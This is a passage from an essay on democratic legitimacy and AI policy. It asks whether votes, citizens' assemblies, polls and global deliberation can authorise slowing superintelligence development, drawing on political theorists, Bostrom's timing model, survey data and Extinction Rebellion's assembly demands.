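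González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, replies that the voter is answering two different questions. A is her view of which policy is just, and B is her view of what the government should do, given that people need a common authority. Some Egyptians who disliked President Mohamed Morsi's policies may have been in a similar position in 2013, when they protested against the coup that removed him.

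An advocate who loses a fair vote can therefore still think that AI is moving too fast, say so in public and campaign for another vote. To pass the test, they only have to stop claiming that the public supports them and accept that the government may act on the result.

An advocate who fails the test has a flawed argument, but that doesn't invalidate a vote to slow AI. If the process was fair, the vote's authority would come from the people who voted. Some campaigners' willingness to ignore a defeat would matter only if they had also influenced the choice of speakers or the wording of the question.

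### Why obey a verdict at all?

Whether an advocate may reject a verdict depends partly on why democratic decisions have authority. In *Debate*, the philosopher Richard Arneson holds that democratic government is legitimate, when it is, because over time it "produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative". One of his reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, is that nobody is entitled to a share of political power for its own sake, because it is power over other people and only protecting those people's rights or interests can justify it.

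This view makes it fairly easy to reject an unfavourable verdict. González-Ricoy quotes Arneson as saying that people with the power to carry out the correct policy "should do so", even if not everyone affected agrees. Someone who was sure that AI should be slowed could then slow it even after the public voted against doing so, as long as the results really were better. Those results would include any damage to democracy, since overriding one vote makes it easier for the next government to override another.

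But an advocate who holds Arneson's view also gains less from winning a vote. A favourable vote might help a slowdown last, and it might be evidence that the slowdown is wise, but it wouldn't make the slowdown right. Premise 5 would become the claim that deliberation leads to better decisions than lobbying does. Anyone who believes that has some reason to doubt their own judgement when a panel disagrees with them.

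People can also value democracy for its results in general without valuing it for one particular result. Divya Siddarth runs the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public input on AI around the world. *AI + Democracy* (Siddarth, 2025) calls democracy "a useful technology for large scale decision making" that reconciles people's values, gathers information and limits concentrated power. Like Lazar and Pascal, Siddarth thinks public input alone does little to limit power. Someone could want public control of AI for these reasons while expecting the public to vote for speed.

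Thomas Christiano, another philosopher, thinks that an equal say matters in itself. He starts from the idea that everyone's interests count equally. People often misjudge those interests, especially other people's, and they need to be able to see that society treats them as equals. When they disagree about how to run a society they share, only giving each of them an equal say can meet that need.

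On Christiano's view, an advocate who expects to win a vote does nothing wrong, since people may promote their own ideas of justice within a fair system. An advocate who overrides a lost vote does something wrong even if the slowdown saves lives, because they treat everyone else's judgement as worth less than their own. However, a panel of 100 gives an equal say only to its 100 members, which is close to Lafont's objection. So an advocate could consistently obey a referendum and disregard a panel, but then a panel's vote for a slowdown wouldn't bind anyone either.

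David Estlund combines the two approaches. In his view, democratic procedures have authority because they reach good decisions more often than a random choice would, and more often than any other procedure that all reasonable citizens could accept. If they did no better than chance, a government could toss a coin instead, which would be just as fair. Because the authority belongs to the procedure, it extends to some wrong decisions, much as a jury's verdict is still binding when the jury is mistaken.

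An advocate who loses can escape Estlund's conclusion by arguing that the public does worse than chance on this kind of question. Small differences in individual accuracy greatly affect how often the majority is right. If 101 people vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, perhaps because of a misleading briefing, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time.

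Superintelligence is unfamiliar enough that people could plausibly be less than 50% likely to judge it correctly. Then a vote to slow AI would be as suspect as a vote to speed it up, and an advocate who believes this shouldn't ask for one. Assuming that the public is highly reliable also creates a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a majority is almost certain to be right, the people it outvotes have a powerful reason to change their minds as well as to obey.

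### Extinction Rebellion's fixed target

Environmentalists faced this problem long before AI campaigners. A few were ready to give up on democracy, including the scientist James Lovelock, who said it might be necessary to "put democracy on hold for a while". Many others hoped that deliberation would lead people to greener decisions. Machin and Smith (2014), in *Ends, Means, Beginnings*, put democratic means ahead of green ends and doubt that deliberation can do this reliably, because people will still disagree however well they deliberate.

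A thesis by Wong explains why nobody can guarantee both democracy and environmental protection. No procedure can accept whatever opinions people have, adopt any view they all share and always reach a green decision, because people might all share a view that isn't green. Likewise, if every member of an assembly wants to accelerate AI, the assembly can't both respect their wishes and slow AI down.

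An advocate can therefore say that the assembly's verdict settles the matter only if they accept that it may choose fast development. Otherwise, they could filter the assembly's opinions, for example by choosing only members who already worry about AI. They could also give the decision to experts or write a limit on AI into the constitution.

Extinction Rebellion, the climate group that Pull the Plug's Frieda Lurken helped to found, demanded both a specific policy and a democratic process for choosing policy. Extinction Rebellion (2020) called on the British government to tell the truth about the climate emergency, cut greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2025, and "be led by the decisions of" a citizens' assembly. But an assembly that studied the 2025 target might have found it far too costly and chosen 2035, in which case the government couldn't have both met the target and followed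 the assembly.

Extinction Rebellion's plan lets the assembly's members choose the route, and perhaps the date, but not the goal. In its answers to common questions, the group says that the government would ask the assembly to recommend how to "reach net zero and stop biodiversity loss". The group could have said that 2025 was just its opening position, and DW's *Citizens' Assemblies* describes it as wanting an assembly to consider drastic proposals, including the 2025 target.

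Parliament restricted its own assembly in much the same way. Six select committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, which began meeting in January 2020. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2020) reports that the members had to recommend how Britain should reach net zero by 2050, a goal and a date that were already law. In *The Citizens’ Assembly on climate change is starting with one hand tied*, written for Extinction Rebellion, van de Geer (2020) expected the government to ignore the findings. Extinction Rebellion was in a weak position to object to the fixed date because it had fixed an earlier one itself.

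O'Malley makes a different criticism in *Extinction Rebellion’s climate change plan is bad*. He thinks a citizens' assembly can help a country agree on a principle, as Ireland's did on abortion. But Britain's main parties had already accepted net zero, which left decades of trade-offs over taxes, energy and planning. He thinks those decisions should be made by politicians, whom voters can remove. By this reasoning, AI is a better subject for an assembly than climate change, since Britain hasn't yet agreed whether frontier AI should go more slowly.

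For *What change?*, Falanga and Carvalho (2025) studied the group's documents and interviewed activists in Britain, Italy and Portugal. They find it paradoxical that the group criticises electoral politics while the assemblies it supports remain closely connected to party politics. They also question how much democratic legitimacy the group attributes to assemblies, since it calls for social pressure from outside them too.

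The group's demands on AI are more consistent. Extinction Rebellion's *March Against the Machines* (2026), an account of the February march through London, asks for a pause "long enough for people to decide together what we are building". Such a pause would end once people had decided, and they might decide to build. The account also calls for strong safeguards now and for citizens to decide what AI's limits should be. An assembly could find some of the safeguards excessive, but it would have far more freedom than one with a fixed target.

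### An invitation to a world assembly

In February 2025 Missions Publiques, working with Yale and Stanford, announced an international coalition to hold citizens' assemblies on AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss the risks of AI, soon urged readers to get involved. The author thought the assemblies could make AI safety look more or less important to politicians, and feared that most assemblies would hardly discuss it. The post compares this to an imaginary world climate assembly in the early 1970s that decides to deal with air pollution and leave climate change for later, a decision politicians could then have cited for decades.

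The author wanted scientists to speak in public so that assembly members would think of inviting them as experts. The author also suggested that funders consider paying for videos and documentaries that future members might see, and that well-informed readers consider applying if assemblies accepted volunteers.

Most of this is ordinary politics. People who think the public is ignoring a danger may try to draw attention to it, and an assembly can't reach a considered opinion about a risk that nobody mentions. The author also told readers to be open about their motives, declare conflicts of interest and avoid taking over the discussion or flooding assemblies with applications. The post doesn't call for a slowdown, and it warns experts and members against promoting a single solution.

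The suggestion that readers apply for seats is harder to defend, because it could distort a lottery without anybody cheating. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 100 seats, ten of whom belong to the AI safety community. On average, those ten people will get one seat. If another 100 people from that community volunteer, the community will have 110 of the 1,100 volunteers and get about ten seats. Organisers can prevent this by asking volunteers for their opinions and taking these into account in the draw. Van de Geer notes that Climate Assembly UK matched its members to the population on attitudes to climate change as well as on age, education and other traits.

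The post doesn't discuss what readers should do if an assembly fully briefed on catastrophic risk voted to press ahead, so it leaves open whether the argument treats democracy as a means to a fixed end. Its author wanted the danger on the agenda, and someone can want that without insisting on a particular verdict.

### Promising to accept the result

Advocates have several replies to the charge that they are using democracy for their own ends. The simplest is that expecting to win a fair vote isn't bad faith. Opposition parties call for early elections when polls favor them, but the elections aren't a sham, because the parties usually concede if they lose.

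Calling one vote after another until the result is favourable would be bad faith. If the public is so evenly divided that each panel has a 50% chance of backing a slowdown, the chance that at least one of three panels will back it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A campaign that publicised only the favourable results would mislead people about what the public thinks.

Advocates could guard against this by committing themselves before anyone draws the lottery. They could publish the question, the options (including faster development), how large a majority they would treat as decisive, and how many years they would wait before asking again. They could also promise to stop claiming public support if they lost.

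This commitment would also give their opponents a reason to accept a slowdown. Lazar and Manuali (2025) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that people who lose a political contest have a clear reason to accept defeat when the procedure was transparent and democratic. An AI company that lost would have less reason to do so if it knew the winners would never have accepted defeat themselves.

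Pull the Plug comes closest to a commitment of this kind. It asks the government to carry out whatever assemblies decide, which would include a decision to build faster, though Pull the Plug hasn't yet had to accept such a decision. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence doesn't pass the test, because an informed public that wanted to go ahead would still need scientists' consensus. The institute can defend that condition on safety grounds, but not on the grounds that the public should decide.

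Some advocates couldn't sincerely promise to accept a panel's decision. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Nobody could expect people who believe this to stand aside because 60 of 100 panel members voted to go ahead. They can argue for a ban because of the danger, without claiming that its authority comes from the public. Some of their opponents would be no more willing to give way. A panel's verdict would probably not have changed Matthew Barnett's mind, for example.

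Advocates can also believe that the danger is enough to justify a slowdown and that a public vote would be enough on its own. Even a poll majority helps a case that rests on danger, because governments find popular policies easier to enforce and keep. But advocates who say that the public has decided when they win a vote, and that it doesn't understand the danger when they lose, are not treating the vote as a separate reason.

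An advocate who is sure that an informed public would agree still has reason to ask the public. In González-Ricoy's example, you win a free hiking weekend for your group of friends and invite all of them except Julie, who hates hiking. She would have said no, but she is offended that you decided for her. A government that slowed AI because people *would* have voted for it would be treating them as you treated Julie. Even if the policy were right, the government couldn't call it the public's choice.

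Finally, people who favour speed also choose the forums that suit them. Trump's supporters can point to an election in which AI was hardly an issue. Companies have helped pay for panels on how AI agents should behave, but not for one on whether to build more powerful models. Advocates of a slowdown can fairly say that the question was never in a neutral forum, so they aren't taking it away from one. This is a good reason to apply the test to both sides, but it doesn't help an advocate who fails it.

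### Does keeping the choice open justify waiting?

Advocates may also say that democracy itself justifies a pause, even before any vote. The public can reverse a pause the following year, but it can't choose anything if AI has killed everyone or taken control away from humans. Someone who cares about the public's right to decide should therefore want to wait until the public has decided, whichever way they expect the vote to go.

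Christiano's theory gives this some support. On his view, a society can't democratically abolish the democratic rights of some of its members, because a vote gets its authority from all members' equality. Losing control to AI would take those rights away from everybody. But a public that votes to continue AI development is only accepting a risk of losing control, as democracies accept a risk of nuclear war when they keep nuclear weapons. Christiano's rule doesn't set a limit on that risk, so somebody still has to decide how much is too much.

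Waiting also involves irreversible losses. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. Superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Bostrom compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would have about 1,400, because their risk of dying would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it now raises their life expectancy when

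(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true if x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

The calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it is an argument against a permanent prohibition rather than a pause. Bostrom's figures can also show roughly what a pause would have to achieve. Suppose that the risk today is 10% and that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies during each year of waiting. If a year's pause reduces the risk to r, it raises life expectancy when

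1 + 0.975 × (1 − r) × 1,400 > 0.9 × 1,400

This requires r to be below about 7.8%. On these assumptions, the pause would be worthwhile if a year of safety research reduced the risk by a little more than two percentage points.

In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and safety improves slowly. In many cases, the best strategy is to move quickly until developers can build the system, then pause briefly before using it fully. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

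The models in Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* count only people alive now, and they would favour longer delays if they gave much weight to future generations. Bostrom leaves that question for later work. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote it as a general case for acceleration anyway. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

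The public can still decide later if some people die during a pause, but not if humanity goes extinct. Advocates can therefore accept Bostrom's figures and still say that a pause better protects collective choice. But a woman with terminal cancer could answer that she will die during the pause, before she can take part in any later decision, and that nobody asked her whether she agreed to wait.

The argument that a pause keeps the choice open also works only if the public may eventually choose to go ahead. Suppose that development stops for six months while an assembly studies the question, and a parliament then votes to resume it. An advocate could object that this decision is irreversible and that the country should wait for another assembly. They could repeat the objection after every vote to resume, and the public would never be able to end the pause.

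That could still be the right rule. Constitutions prevent ordinary majorities from making some decisions, and González-Ricoy accepts that democratic mistakes can be "morally too gross" to respect, or can harm people who have no vote, such as children. But a rule that applies whatever the public says can't rest on a public mandate. Its supporters would have to justify it by the danger alone, and would again face the dispute over who bears the burden of proof.

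## Can one country's public decide for everyone affected?

Most of the polls and votes on slowing AI come from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Frontier AI could help or harm the other 96%, as well as people not yet born. Even with a perfect mandate from its voters, the United States might not be entitled to decide for everyone else.

Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A vote can't settle who gets to vote, because someone would first have to decide who could take part in it. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that theorists have focused too narrowly on who takes part, and should also ask which people and places a decision applies to and which issues it may cover. A decision to slow only American AI companies may therefore need a different public from a decision to slow AI companies everywhere.

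### Who should have a say?

Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* describes three main answers to the boundary problem. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who must obey it. The affinity principle, which has fewer supporters, gives a say to people with shared national, social or cultural ties. If Congress ordered American companies to slow down, the all-subjected and affinity principles would mostly leave the decision to Americans, while the all-affected principle would include nearly everyone alive.

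In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Robert Goodin, a leading defender of the all-affected principle, asks why countries base their electorates on geography. Neighbours used to affect one another more often and more deeply than strangers did, so it made sense for them to make rules together. But distance was always a rough guide to who affects whom, and globalisation has made it a worse one. An AI agent that escaped from a data centre in Texas could reach a hospital in Nairobi as quickly as one in Dallas.

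We can't always tell who a decision affects until the vote is over. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, Goodin imagines Britain voting on whether to give 5% of its national income to its former African colonies. A yes vote would affect many Africans, but a no vote would change nothing for them, so it seems they would have had no right to vote. Goodin concludes that everyone who *might* be affected should have a vote, which means nearly everyone in the world on nearly everything. Such a wide vote sounds less absurd for superintelligence than for most policies, because superintelligence could kill people in every country or cure their diseases.

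Another difficulty is how many votes each person should get. Goodin thinks equal votes are fair in ordinary elections because representatives deal with many issues, and people with little at stake in one have more at stake in another. That reasoning doesn't apply to a body with a single task, such as a school board, but giving more votes to people with more at stake would encourage everyone to exaggerate their stake. Goodin would instead create a higher tier of government with limited powers over many cross-border matters, and give every person one vote for its representatives. By this reasoning, a single world referendum on superintelligence would be harder to justify than a world parliament, which would take much longer to set up.

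People not yet born can't vote. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, mentions that proxies could represent them, but living people would have to choose the proxies. One proxy might ask for caution so that future people exist at all, while another might ask for cures to be ready when future people are born. If the proxies had votes in proportion to the number of future people, they would easily outvote the living, and whoever appointed them would in effect make the decision.

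### Opinion outside the United States

Enthusiasm for AI varies widely between countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Overall, nearly as many people said AI made them excited as said nervous, and many said both.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries, more people were mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited. About half of adults in both the United States and Brazil were mainly concerned, compared with 16% in South Korea. Latin America may therefore be less enthusiastic than the Ipsos survey suggests. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and it interviews people by phone or in person in most countries, whereas Ipsos relies mainly on online panels.

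People's excitement or nervousness about AI doesn't show how fast they want it developed. Someone in Jakarta may be excited about AI and still want the companies to slow down. Many people also know little about AI. In the median country in Pew's survey, 34% had heard or read a lot about it and 47% a little.

A worldwide majority would depend mostly on people outside the West, because Europe and North America (here the United States and Canada) have only about 14% of the world's population. Suppose that 65% of people there wanted AI slowed. A global majority would then need about 48% support everywhere else:

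(50 − 0.14 × 65) ÷ 0.86 ≈ 48

An average across countries can therefore be misleading. If a survey of 32 countries, half of them in Europe and North America, found 65% support for a slowdown in each of those and 40% in each of the others, the average across countries would be 52.5%, an apparent majority. Weighting the two regions by population would put support at only 43.5%. Ipsos counts every country equally in its averages, so India and Ireland have the same weight.

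Online panels also miss the more than two billion people who don't use the internet. In poorer countries, panel members tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than the population, so they may have more to gain from AI. Answers are also subject to agreement bias, which is stronger in some countries than in others. An Indonesian who agrees that AI is exciting and a German who disagrees may therefore differ less than their answers suggest.

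### Slowing alone or with rivals

Americans may want AI slowed only if China slows too. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. But AI could develop more slowly without America losing its lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether to reduce that risk by slowing down if America might fall behind.

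Other pollsters found more tolerance for falling behind. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that more Republicans wanted AI regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned ceding an advantage to China. In an earlier survey, from March 2025, a majority of 2,299 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. People may see regulation as a smaller sacrifice than a slowdown, which could explain why the Politico poll found them more divided.

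These polls differ in date, sample and wording, so they can't show how much mentioning China changes people's minds. An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, is more useful because respondents answered the same question twice. At first, 19% wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the figure rose to 33%, though 50% still wanted limits. A real campaign would repeat the warning for months and might persuade more people, but advocates of a slowdown could reply.

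A poll's wording can also make caution seem like a way to compete. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute found that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over racing ahead, according to TIME. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who feared China had a reason to choose it.

Americans seem to want both safety and for their country to lead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. Ortutay and Sanders report that in AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

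An agreement that slowed both countries could satisfy both wishes, but voters who back a joint slowdown haven't given their government a mandate to slow down alone and fall behind if the talks fail. Supporting the nuclear freeze, for example, didn't mean supporting one-sided American disarmament. A government also can't reach an agreement, even if its voters tell it to, unless its rival is willing.

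A pollster could find out which mandate people would give by randomly dividing respondents into three groups. The pollster would tell one group that America would slow down alone, tell another that China had also agreed to slow down and that inspectors could verify it, and tell the third nothing about China. The differences between their answers would show how much support for a slowdown depends on what China does.

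Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out when a halt would serve a country's own interests. One of them is Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which would harm both. The best choice depends on how bad each state thinks losing control would be, compared with the value of winning safely, and the model has four possible results:

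- If both think losing control would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does.
- If both fear it somewhat less, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. This resembles the stag hunt that Landemore and Tang describe.
- If only the leader fears it enough, the leader pauses and the country behind tries to overtake.
- If neither fears it enough, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.

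A mandate for a unilateral slowdown makes most sense if the leader would pause anyway, while a mandate for an agreement makes sense if a lack of trust is the obstacle. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, and they cite polls as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control. But much of that evidence is American, and China's government doesn't have to win elections.

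### Do other countries have to agree?

The model has only two players, but the result would also affect about 190 other countries. If the United States and China paused, a company in France or the United Arab Emirates might keep developing AI. The two powers would then be tempted to stop the company, for instance by withholding chips. A doctor in Lagos who was hoping for better AI diagnosis could have to wait years longer because of an agreement that no Nigerian had approved.

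The objection is stronger if the doctor's country has different priorities. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore contrasts a Western emphasis on precaution with a "development-first framing more common in Africa and India". A pause might also preserve the lead of the countries that imposed it. India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because it thinks the treaty unfairly allows only five countries to keep nuclear weapons.

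Advocates of a pause can reply that racing imposes risks on the same people without their consent, and gives them even less in return. If American or Chinese developers lose control of superintelligence, Nigerians could die with everyone else. If the developers keep control, their governments could decide how much of the benefit to share and might stop other countries from building their own systems.

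Under the all-affected principle, outsiders are entitled to a say in both the race and the pause, so their lack of consent is not a reason to choose one over the other. The choice depends more on whether we distinguish endangering people from failing to help them. An American company that stops its own research may disappoint the doctor in Lagos, but it takes away nothing she was owed, whereas a company that risks her life needs a justification. This distinction supports a country's right to pause its own companies, but not a right to stop a Nigerian one.

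Under the all-subjected principle, people who must obey a rule should have a say in it, so Nigerians should also have a say in a ban that Washington and Beijing would enforce on them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests a fairer arrangement. The treaty, which nearly every country has joined, promises countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI treaty could likewise promise other countries access to existing models, and it could also give them a vote on when the pause should end.

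### Asking the whole world

Landemore's plan for global deliberation has three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do and what it should never be allowed to do, and would produce a draft within months. People from different countries would then improve the draft by discussing it online. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft.

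Landemore accepts that the chatbot stage would have "limited legitimacy" because its participants might not represent humanity. This is a serious problem for a question about the pace of AI development, since people who dislike AI are less likely to use a chatbot. The models that summarise the answers could also distort them. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 models with survey data from 88 countries and found that the models' output often reflected more extreme values than the average person's.

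A global assembly chosen by lottery would avoid the bias towards chatbot users. If 100 members matched the world's population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. The Chinese members might not feel free to criticise their government's policy, and American politicians could easily dismiss the assembly's verdict because 96 of its members were foreign.

Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, proposes a less centralised system in which communities and countries would hold their own assemblies. International meetings would set aside time to hear the results, starting with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) says this could help by "strengthening mandates for coordinated governance action". National assemblies might strengthen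 those mandates more than a global one would, because each government would hear from its own citizens.

Companies and the UN have consulted people across many countries, but none of these exercises was a citizens' assembly with power over AI development.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality | Meta |
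| Recursive Public, 2023 | Volunteers online | Priorities for AI | OpenAI, which funded it |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | How people use AI and what they hope for | Anthropic |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Over 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries | AI governance | National governments |

People in different countries may agree more easily on broad aims than on details. vTaiwan's *Recursive Public* reports that at least 70% of participants agreed on 307 of 389 statements about the global agenda for AI. When a group of young people considered how AI should vary between regions and cultures, only 2 of 51 statements reached that level. A global assembly might likewise agree that AI should be safe but disagree about how long to wait for safe AI.

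The UN Dialogue has the widest membership, but Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes it as a discussion forum that produces no binding outputs. People can't attend as private individuals, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so an ordinary citizen would need to come with an organisation or a government. The United Nations has announced that the Dialogue will next meet in New York in May 2027.

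Citizens have already deliberated across borders on other subjects. By March 2026, a global assembly on climate and food security had finished its international sessions, while supporters of a similar process for AI were still preparing a position paper, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026).

Even Landemore's full plan would not produce binding law. She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence over decades although no court can enforce it. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years would need governments to act on a global verdict much sooner.
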